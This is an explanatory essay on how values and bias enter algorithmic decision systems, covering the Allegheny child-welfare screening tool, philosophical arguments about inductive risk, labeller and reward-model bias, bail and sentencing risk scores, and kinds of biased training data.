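Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a system of this kind since August 2016. It was the first in child welfare, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. When someone calls the county's hotline, staff can look up hundreds of data points about the people involved, including criminal records and earlier contact with child welfare. Nobody can systematically weigh all of this for every call, so the tool reduces it to one score, as *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains.

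The score reflects the chance that the child will be placed in foster care within two years. *AI Mismatches* (2025) reports that a score above a certain threshold makes an investigation mandatory, unless a supervisor overrides it through a separate process. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* notes that the county has to investigate when a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, regardless of the score.

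Before the launch, the academics Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill reviewed the ethics of the tool. Allegheny County reports that they found it appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives, and that they saw an ethical problem in not using the most accurate measure. This is a good argument for having a score, but it doesn't help the county set the threshold, because making p more accurate gives no information about C_FP or C_FN.

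The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation that audited the tool, regards design choices like this one as policy decisions. It points out that the same people can be rated as more or less in need of investigation depending on how the designers built the tool.

### Could the system just report the probability?

One natural reply is to separate the estimate from the decision. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is not the scientist's business. Scientists could assign probabilities, and other people could decide what to do about them. (Jeffrey was less sure of this than his reputation suggests. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, points out that he described it as a view we "seem to have been driven to", and one with "great difficulties".)

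An advantage of this reply is that one probability can serve several decisions. Allegheny County also runs a system called Hello Baby, which identifies families who might need early help. An unnecessary offer of help is much less bad than an unnecessary investigation, and *AI Mismatches* finds that Hello Baby needs only moderate performance to be valuable. An agency could use the same estimate for both purposes, with two thresholds, provided that the developers hadn't already built one judgement about how bad each error is into it. The developers could also publish a formula for setting the threshold. They can say that anyone who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary investigation should investigate above 0.1, without holding that view themselves.

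Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that to settle on a probability of 0.2 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.2, so the problem returns. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. An ideal reasoner would adjust its confidence as evidence came in, without ever having to accept anything. They are probably right about the ideal reasoner, but a real agency has to report a particular number, and somebody has to decide that the number is good enough to report.

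In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives Jeffrey's side an argument that it lacked in 1956. Human scientists are nothing like ideal reasoners, but a computer might come closer. Johnson leaves open whether this argument works, and argues that it would apply to very few real systems, because developers build most of them to classify things and not just to assign probabilities. Johnson compares two programs that detect people. One only switches on the lights in an office, so 70% accuracy is inconvenient but acceptable, while the other stops a car from hitting pedestrians and needs to be nearly perfect.

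Reporting a result can also involve making a decision. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing partly from the form in which they must report their results. If a hotline worker's screen shows "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a percentage, whoever set the cutoffs has already made part of the decision.

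How much this matters depends on what people do with the scores. Johnson cites research in which risk scores influenced judges and often increased the disparities in their sentences. Caseworkers may be harder to influence. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and didn't account for context. They were unlikely to change their decisions to match the score. This is close to the division of labour Jeffrey proposed, although a mandatory threshold like Allegheny's removes part of that division.

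### Choices that come before the probability

Even if people treat the score as mere information, the developers had to make several choices before they could produce it.

The developers of the Allegheny tool had to choose what to predict. They chose foster care as a proxy for long-term maltreatment, but hotline workers want to know whether a child is safe now. Even a perfect prediction of foster care wouldn't answer that question. If the developers had chosen to predict another call to the hotline within a year, the tool would have given the same family a different probability, and both probabilities could have been correct.

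They also had to choose how to measure error. Suppose that half of the families in a dataset have one earlier report against them and half have three. The outcome that the developers are predicting later occurs in 20% of the families with one report and 24% of those with three. The developers use a simple model, in which risk = a × the number of earlier reports, and the computer looks for the value of a that gives the least error. One common measure of error is squared error, as in the hiring model. Another is log loss, the average of −log(the probability that the model gave to what happened), which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

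| Earlier reports | True rate | Model fitted by squared error | Model fitted by log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 9.2% | 10.4% |
| Three | 24% | 27.6% | 31.3% |

With a threshold of 10%, families with one earlier report are investigated if the developers chose log loss, but not if they chose squared error. The results differ because the model can't fit the truth. If it could give each group its own risk, both measures would lead to predictions of 20% and 24%, and the choice between them wouldn't matter. Real models are far more flexible than this one, but they rarely fit the truth exactly.

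There is no agreed reason to call either measure the correct one. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, observe that it isn't clear why anyone should minimise squared error rather than some other function. The facts leave the choice open, but a moral value need not settle it. A search engine can list incomparable pages alphabetically, and an engineer who picks squared error because it is the software's default may have no view about families.

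Finally, developers have to decide when to stop testing a model. Suppose they have tested it on 1,000 old cases and could test it on another 10,000 with six months' more work. Whether they should depends on what will happen to families if the model reports a probability of 0.2 when it should have reported 0.3. Sterkenburg thinks Rudner's argument applies most naturally to the decision that a model is good enough. The argument seems hardest to resist there, because even someone who only reports probabilities has to stop checking them at some point.

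### Could developers make these choices with only the truth in mind?

A defender of neutrality could concede that developers make choices everywhere and still hold that a good developer makes them only to find the truth. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five qualities of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers call these epistemic values because they are supposed to help us find the truth, and contrast them with moral and social values.

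Johnson denies that anyone can keep the two kinds apart. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that a preference for simplicity takes on the values of the society where people apply it. Johnson's example is Ambien, a sleeping pill. American regulators approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later it emerged that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. It was simple to assume that one dose would suit everyone, but the assumption seemed natural only because researchers treated men's bodies as the standard.

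But the simple assumption in this example was also false, so even a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had a reason to test it. Johnson could reply that nobody can test every assumption, and that which ones researchers test depends on whose safety they have in mind. That seems right, but it is the argument from inductive risk again, and it doesn't show that simplicity is itself a social value.

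Sterkenburg thinks Johnson's argument is too hasty, and examines the reasons behind the design of a real program. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits from American mail. They designed it on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in another. That belief about shapes is a good reason for the design. But they also used squared error to measure the network's mistakes, because their training method needed a smooth measure and couldn't work with a simple count. They chose it for convenience, which is not evidence about digits. Sterkenburg concludes that designers always have both sorts of reason, and leaves open whether convenience should be grouped with moral and social values.

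Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, relies on mathematics instead. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that, averaged over every possible pattern in the world, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. If a program has two families left to classify as safe or at risk, there are four possible combinations of true answers. Whatever the program predicts, it will get both families right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so on average it will be right half the time, the same as tossing a coin. Dotan infers that accuracy gives us no reason to prefer one method to another, and that this makes the other epistemic values hard to justify on purely epistemic grounds. The natural way to settle the choice, Dotan concludes, is to bring in non-epistemic values.

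The argument's weak point is that its averaging counts all four combinations as equally likely. That amounts to assuming that the files on past families contain no information about the next one, which nobody who builds such a program believes. Sterkenburg agrees with Dotan that a method needs some further assumption, but it can be a factual one, for instance that families with similar histories face similar risks. Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non‑epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, also reject Dotan's reading of the theorem. They argue that only epistemic values played a part in the work of a robot scientist, described in 2004, that could propose hypotheses, carry out experiments and interpret the results. Rudner would presumably ask how strong a result had to be before the robot accepted it, and who decided that.

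### The values that researchers state

Dotan also worked with Abeba Birhane and colleagues on a qualitative study of what machine-learning researchers say they value. The study analysed the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading conferences in the field, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. The team labelled individual sentences with the values expressed, usually more than one per sentence. In the 2021 version of the study, 87% of the papers appealed to performance, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). Generalisation, efficiency, interpretability and novelty were also common.

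Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), concludes that even technical-sounding values such as accuracy are not politically neutral. A count of sentences can't establish this by itself. It shows what influential researchers say they are trying to achieve, and most of them could answer that nobody is against accuracy. The better argument is that if researchers win recognition mainly for performance, they will put less effort into other things, and later research will build on their choices. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) argues along these lines that values help to shape the discipline itself, using the rise of deep learning as its case. But Rudner would have classed this influence with the choice of research problems, which a defender of value-free prediction can admit is a matter of values.

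### The case of causal search

The argument may not apply to some algorithms. *Are algorithms necessarily biased?*, a conference abstract, proposes causal search algorithms as an exception. Scientists use these to work out what causes what. Suppose a researcher has data on families' incomes, children's absences from school and reports of neglect. The algorithm starts by linking every variable to every other. It then tests whether each pair is still related when other variables are held fixed. If income and reports are unrelated among families whose children miss the same amount of school, it removes their link. Further steps give some of the remaining links a direction.

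Values seem most likely to enter a prediction when the researcher chooses the variables. According to the abstract, however, scientists have rules for this, drawn from the study of causal explanation, such as choosing variables that they could in principle change independently of each other. None of these rules concerns who will benefit from the result. The abstract also argues that attempts to remove bias would make no sense if bias were unavoidable. This is less persuasive, since people can sensibly try to reduce bias without expecting to eliminate it.

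The tests pose a harder problem for this view, because with limited data no test can establish that two variables are exactly unrelated. The program therefore needs a cutoff, which is what Rudner was writing about. Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, argues that when researchers want to estimate the size of a causal effect, the program should guard mainly against removing real links.

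So causal search does involve inductive risk. But Malinsky prefers one error to the other in order to get the estimate right, not to protect anybody's welfare. If the researcher only wants to understand the causes of neglect, a mistake may lead to nothing worse than a false belief, and it seems a stretch to call the choice of cutoff a matter of ethics. It becomes one once an agency uses the result to decide which families should get help.

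### Which values does the argument allow?

Heather Douglas, the philosopher who has done most to revive Rudner's argument, argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough but must not take the place of evidence. An official who thinks that investigations traumatise families may raise the threshold for investigating from 0.1 to 0.5, but may not report a probability of 0.2 as 0.05 to keep investigators away.

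Rudner shows that someone has to judge how bad each mistake would be, but not that this judgement is arbitrary or that a system which depends on it must be prejudiced against anybody. His argument doesn't make every way of weighing the errors acceptable, just as the existence of incomparable pages doesn't entitle a search engine to favour its advertisers.

A threshold may also make a system non-neutral in Phillips-Brown's sense, depending on the system's aim. If the Allegheny tool's only aim is to predict foster care placement, considering the harm from errors brings in external values. If its aim is to protect children without needless intrusion, avoiding those harms is part of the aim, although the aim doesn't determine how to weigh them.

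Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they were making. For a screening tool, this is fairly easy. Rearranging the formula shows that a threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. An agency that investigates every family above 0.25 is acting as if a miss were three times as bad, even if nobody there has discussed it. It may have chosen 0.25 only because it can't afford more investigators, in which case whoever set the budget made the judgement.

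## How do the biases of individual people enter a system, and does automation reduce them?

The judgements of several people enter a system. Someone turns a goal into a prediction problem, someone else labels the examples, another person sets a threshold, and a judge or recruiter decides whether to follow the score. Any of them may be prejudiced or hold opinions that others don't share. How much automation can reduce a system's bias depends partly on how much of that bias comes from individuals.

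### Framing the problem

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe what one of them saw during six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary that they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people who wanted to finance a car but had poor credit. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of these "leads". Nobody had a measure of quality, so the team kept replacing it with something else:

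1. A good lead is someone whom a dealer can finance.
2. Dealers have different rules, so the program should predict which dealer would approve which person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved.
3. Credit scores matter a lot for approval, so the program could predict those instead. CarCorp had them for only about 10% of its leads, as ranges that overlapped.
4. Analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the program should predict whether the score was above 500.

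For people close to 500, the models did barely better than chance, and the company halted the project. Had it worked, the second version, which matched people to dealers, would have given nearly everyone a chance with some dealer. The last version, a cutoff at 500, would have sent no dealer anyone below it, even if dealers had financed similar people before. But matching would have reproduced any prejudices the dealers already had, whereas the cutoff might have brought dealers customers they would otherwise have overlooked. Passi and Barocas don't think it is obvious which is fairer.

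Nobody on the team discussed the question. Missing data and the price of buying more influenced the outcome far more than anyone's moral beliefs did. This was one project at one company, although Passi and Barocas say they saw much the same in others. The case suggests that people who frame a problem can change who benefits from a system without being prejudiced against anybody.

Sometimes the goal chosen for a system causes the harm. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that try to predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. A university could spend $20,000 on full tuition for one poor student, or offer $5,000 each to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four would each pay the remaining $15,000, bringing in $60,000 a year, or $240,000 over four years. A program that made these predictions perfectly would help the university favour richer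 students, even if nobody involved disliked the poor.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) notes that the people who frame a problem also choose which facts the program may use and which population it covers. One CarCorp analyst blamed the failure on the population, explaining that everyone in it had trouble getting credit and that there are thousands of reasons for bad credit that no database records.

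### Labelling the examples

Labellers decide what counts as the right answer. A company that wants to detect abusive posts pays people to rate some, and usually trains its program on the average of a few ratings per post. If the labellers share a prejudice, the program will learn it as though it were a fact about the posts. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes a competition to build programs that match human graders' marks on essays, and warns that such programs may also match the graders' prejudices about how students write.

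In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured how much labels depend on who provides them. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, and then asked about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, for instance by asking why there was no white history month. Another five were in African American English, with no swearing or racist content, and the last five just contained swearing.

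People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the racist posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means the scale accounts for roughly a third of the variation between people's average ratings. More conservative labellers were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The labellers' race mattered less. On average, Black participants rated the racist posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59.

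A second study used 571 posts with six labellers for each, which is closer to how companies collect labels. The link between racist beliefs and lower ratings appeared again, but fewer of the other links did.

Averaging reduces some of these skews. Suppose each rating is the sum of how offensive the post is, a skew that all the labellers share, and a skew peculiar to the individual. If the individual skews are independent, averaging nine labellers' ratings cuts the typical effect of those skews to a third (one over the square root of nine) but leaves the shared skew unchanged. One bigoted labeller therefore matters much less than how the company recruited the whole group.

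Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a popular program for detecting toxic comments. Its scores for racist posts were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs. This doesn't prove that its labellers were racists, because toxicity detectors are known to rely too heavily on rude words, and a program that did so would miss politely worded racism no matter who labelled its examples.

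It isn't always clear whether a difference between labellers is a bias. There is no record of how offensive a post is, as there is of whether a borrower repaid a loan. Sap and colleagues use "bias" both for variation in ratings and for harmful errors, such as treating a dialect as toxic. Developers can reject the harmful errors on moral grounds, but when labellers disagree about a post full of swearing, developers have to decide whose sense of offence should count.

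### Rating a chatbot's answers

People who rate a chatbot's answers usually choose the better of two. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score higher.

This process can turn a small majority among raters into a large one in the chatbot's answers. Say that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and that the chatbot initially gives each answer half the time. The usual kind of reward model represents this preference as a difference in score of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the standard theory of this training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

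old probability × exp(β × score),

where β measures how hard the training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. With β = 1, the chatbot gives answer A 60% of the time. With β = 5, the odds in favour of A are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the chatbot gives it 88% of the time. The 40% of raters who preferred B now get it only 12% of the time, even if nobody was prejudiced and the reward model represented everyone accurately.

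Reward models don't represent their raters very well. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's language model Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama. They had the models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same human choices to train both a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model, but the first scored variations of "Love" highest and the second scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

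Across 54 prompts, reward models built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, while those built on Llama tended to favour words about freedom and success. Christian and colleagues found this medium-sized difference in the underlying language models too, even in versions trained only to predict text. When they trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical data, the difference was surprisingly durable.

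One-word answers are a crude measure of values, and neither love nor freedom is a wrong answer. But if two models are supposed to represent the same raters and give different answers, at least one represents them inaccurately. A company could recruit a perfectly balanced group of raters and still end up with values that came from its base model's training text.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with the opinions of different demographic groups on controversial topics. The models matched several groups' opinions poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Asking for a particular group's preferences in the prompt did not solve the problem. The raters cannot be blamed for all of these problems, given the results for Gemma and Llama.

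### Biased programmers or biased data?

People often blame biased software on its programmers, who are mostly men. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation against the alternative that the data are at fault. About 400 machine-learning engineers, most from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers, each had to write a program that predicted people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. They then had to apply it to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

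The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups:

- The first group got biased training data. *Biased Programmers or Biased Data* (2020), a short account of the project, calls this a "dataset of convenience", a sample of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths.
- The second group got representative data.
- The third group got the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
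- The fourth group got the biased data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

The engineers also had to score candidates who were identical except for their sex, so the researchers could see directly whether a program treated men and women differently.

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The study found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test wrote less biased programs. Reminders made the predictions more accurate, but mostly by making them less erratic. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

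The engineers' sex did matter when their programs' predictions were averaged. Two men's programs were more likely to make similar mistakes than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the mixed pair's predictions gave better results. The same arithmetic applied to the labellers, and it gives companies a reason to have mixed teams even if women are no less prejudiced than men.

Programmers' individual prejudice explained very little in this experiment. But the researchers had chosen the target variable, a standardised test that no manager's opinion could distort, and they rewarded accuracy, which discouraged prejudice. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, too few to say much about them. The researchers also supplied the biased data, whereas in a company somebody has to choose and collect it, and that person's prejudices could matter a good deal. The results are evidence against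 blaming the people who write the code, but they don't rule out bias from others involved in building a system.

### The New York bail study

A system that has absorbed some prejudice might still be an improvement on the people it replaces. In a 2002 study cited in *Introduction*, automated decisions on home loans were more accurate and less racially disparate than people's. The best-known evidence comes from bail decisions, in which American judges decide whether to jail defendants until trial or release them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York judges' decisions with those a machine-learning model would have made.

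In one simulation, using predicted risk to choose whom to jail cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people. Alternatively, the courts could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Either could be done while reducing racial disparities.

Nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have reoffended. For example, a judge might see 100 defendants with identical files and release 60 of them, perhaps because their families came to court. If 6 of the 60 reoffend, a model trained on those 60 cases will estimate a 10% risk for everyone with such a file. But if 12 of the 40 jailed defendants would also have reoffended, the true figure is 18%, and the model underestimates the risk because its data don't include what the judge saw.

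The researchers partly solved this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. From the lenient judge's 90, the model selects the 10 with the highest predicted risk to be jailed. That leaves 80 people, the same number as the strict judge released, and their outcomes are known because the lenient judge released them all. If fewer of them reoffend than of the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge.

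This solution only works for defendants whom lenient judges release. An estimate for the whole system also needs assumptions about people whom almost any judge would jail. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) point out in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that the same gap in the records makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm discriminates.

### When judges can overrule the score

The New York simulation also assumes that the model's decision is final. Real courts give the score to a judge, who can ignore it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies Virginia, where courts began using risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail.

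The scores influenced judges. Offenders who just qualified for a recommendation of leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Overall, they sent as many nonviolent offenders to jail or prison as before, and there was no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended.

Much of the explanation is age. In Virginia, being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, while The Washington Informer reports that someone over 30 who has been to prison at least five times gets only nine points for that. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, and they went on doing so. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how the scores changed the treatment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones, and simulated what full obedience would have done:

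| | What happened | If judges had followed every recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | up 4 percentage points | up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | up 12% | up 53% |

Judges were also more willing to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores, which is much harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities across the state, but disparities did grow in the courts where scores had the most influence, partly because of this favouritism and partly because Black defendants had higher scores. Taking away the judges' discretion would have removed both the favouritism and the leniency toward young defendants, but it would not necessarily have narrowed the racial gap. The simulations suggest, though not firmly, that following the scores strictly would have widened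 it. In the final version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people.

The Virginia results also weaken the New York ones. A judge who releases a high-risk 19-year-old may know the risk and still think that jail would be wrong. A study that counts this as a failed prediction will exaggerate how much an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions.

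A more recent study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*), largely avoids this objection. It examined bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where the law allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. It compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that more lenient judges would not look worse just for releasing more people. On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. The results were similar for defendants of different ages and races, so mercy for the young can't explain the increase.

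About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better with a random number generator. But the remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

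Discretion helps when a skilled judge uses it, but most judges in this city lacked that skill. Letting only the best 10% override the score would require identifying them first, which would be hard because they had much the same politics and experience as their colleagues.

A recommendation can also change what judges are willing to do. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This may be because a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice will get less of the blame if the decision goes wrong. Something similar may have happened in Virginia, where average sentences for sex offenders fell after the state introduced a separate score to allow longer sentences for those rated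 high-risk.

### Can algorithms expose discrimination?

Another argument for automation doesn't depend on the algorithm being better than people. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that discrimination is easier to prove when an algorithm is involved, because managers can lie about why they turned somebody down and may not know the real reason themselves.

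Their example is an estate agency accused of not hiring women. The rejected women had more schooling than the men it hired, but the firm says it cares more about work experience. The women's lawyers suspect this is an excuse, and the managers admit nothing. If the firm had used an algorithm, the lawyers could ask for the data, change an applicant's sex and see whether the score changes. (Cowgill and colleagues ran this test on their engineers' programs.) They could also check what the firm had told the program to predict. Suppose the program predicted first-year sales, which put women at a disadvantage, and predicting sales over two years would remove the disadvantage at almost no cost. The firm would then struggle to defend its choice.

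This is a strong argument, because nobody can rerun a manager's decision with one fact changed. But it works only if the firm has kept the data and must hand them over. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that without rules requiring it, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect. The business school Chicago Booth notes that storing so much data can be expensive and that companies will be reluctant to reveal how their algorithms work. In a later article, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues concede that algorithms as used today can increase the risk of discrimination.

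Even complete records would leave some things hidden. If the firm both trains and tests its program on the ratings of managers who underrate women, the program will look accurate. Passi and Barocas point out that nobody can discover such a mistake from the labels alone. The lawyers would need other evidence of how good the women's work was. Records of the final program also may not explain how it came about. At CarCorp, they would have included the cutoff of 500 but not the series of compromises that led to it.

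### What "less biased than people" establishes

Kleinberg and colleagues say that an algorithm, unlike a person, has no ulterior motives. This gives automation an advantage if the worry is about one particular kind of value, such as a judge's feelings about race. A bail score that leaves those feelings out is closer to local neutrality, in Phillips-Brown's sense, than a judge who acts on them. But the score may still use criminal records that reflect unequal policing, and somebody still had to decide what it should predict.

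Whether an algorithm is less biased than people depends on the standard used to compare them. The algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city predicted misconduct better than most of the judges did. Virginia's judges departed from the risk score partly because they thought young people were less blameworthy. If a just sentence takes youth into account, those judges were less biased than the score in that respect, even though they sent riskier people home.

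The comparison also depends on whether we look at how many errors are made or who they affect. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, more or less at random. The chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose all ten switch to one program that wrongly rejects only 5%. Each employer makes half as many mistakes as before, but the applicants in that 5% can't get a job with any of them. If most of those applicants have something in common, such as a gap in employment after an illness, the program is more accurate than the employers were but also more systematically biased.

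## How does biased data produce a biased model?

In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment with engineers, biased data contributed more to biased predictions than the engineers did. But people use the term "biased data" for at least four problems, and collecting more data fixes only one of them.

| Problem | Example | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| People are missing from the sample | A photo collection with few Indian weddings | Yes, if it includes the missing people |
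| A quantity is measured differently across groups | An oxygen sensor that misreads some skin colours | No, the sensor will repeat its error |
| The target variable is a poor proxy | Medical costs standing in for illness | No, costs will still differ from illness |
| The records are accurate but the past was unjust | Lower performance among women who were never trained | No, it will describe the same past more precisely |

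The textbook chapter *Algorithmic Fairness* draws similar distinctions. It says that the absence of some people from the data is relatively easy to fix, but warns that the search for more data can also do harm. For example, IBM released a "diverse" set of faces that turned out to contain millions of photos taken from the internet without consent.

### People missing from the sample

*The Myth of the Impartial Machine* (Parametric Press, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet, a database of 14 million labelled images. The United States has 4% of the world's population but supplied more than 45% of the images, while China and India together supplied 3%. Programs trained on ImageNet often labelled an American bride "bride" and an Indian bride "costume".

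In the best-known case, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo. It used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with each face labelled by skin type. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two public collections of faces that researchers used for testing. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of the first and 79.6% of the second, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the second. The problem could easily go unnoticed in a test on the second collection, because an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. Among the members of parliament, 21.3% were darker-skinned women, so the same error rate adds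 7.4 points.

This is weaker evidence about *training* data than people often assume, because Buolamwini and Gebru measured the skew in the test collections, not in the companies' training data. They also noted that default camera settings are calibrated for lighter skin. Some of the problem may therefore have come from poor pictures of darker faces, and more pictures taken with the same settings wouldn't have fixed that.

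Those error rates are out of date, but later work on face recognition, where a program decides whether two photos show the same person, supports both explanations. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US standards agency, separates two kinds of error. Programs wrongly match different people more often in some groups even when the photos are excellent, possibly because the training images contained too few people from those groups. Failures to match two photos of the same person depend heavily on picture quality, and underexposing dark skin makes them more common. Training on more faces from the underrepresented groups might therefore reduce false matches, but reducing missed matches requires better lighting. NIST now publishes the best and worst error rates across demographic groups for each submitted algorithm, so buyers no longer have to rely on a single average.

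False matches still do serious harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Better training data might have prevented the false match, but the police also had video showing that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

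Outside face recognition, underrepresenting a group in the training data may matter less than most discussions of bias suggest. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit and chest X-rays, removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and tested the models on data that still included that group. They mainly measured how much more often a model recognised favourable cases, such as high earners, in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. Even when they removed the whole group, this gap grew significantly in only two of eight comparisons.

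One of the two was income, where leaving out every woman widened the gap from 8 percentage points to 21. Ceccon and colleagues then put the women back and relabelled 20% of the high earners among them as low earners, which also produced a gap of 21 points.

This makes sense if the same patterns hold in both groups. If education raises men's and women's incomes in much the same way, a model trained only on men will work tolerably well for women. Ceccon and colleagues also warn that adding people with skewed labels can be worse than leaving them out, but their evidence for this is thinner. With 20% of labels wrong, the gap was smaller when the group was left out in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

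### Quantities measured differently

A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates a patient's blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives it as an example of a device whose accuracy varies between racial groups because of differences in skin.

Suppose an oximeter is accurate on light skin but reads three points too high on dark skin, and a hospital's program alerts a nurse when the reading drops below 92%. A dark-skinned patient whose true oxygen level is 90% will show 93%, and the program won't alert the nurse. A million more readings from the same devices would contain the same three-point error. The developers could estimate the error and correct for it with blood tests taken alongside oximeter readings from patients in both groups, and a few hundred tests may be enough.

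### Cases that never reach the records

Many labels don't show whether something happened, only whether somebody recorded it. For each group,

recorded rate = true rate × chance that a case is recorded.

Take two groups of 1,000 people with 100 true cases each. The cases could be crimes, illnesses or fraudulent claims.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that a case is recorded | 60% | 30% |
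| Recorded cases | 60 | 30 |
| Risk according to an accurate model of the records | 6% | 3% |
| True risk | 10% | 10% |

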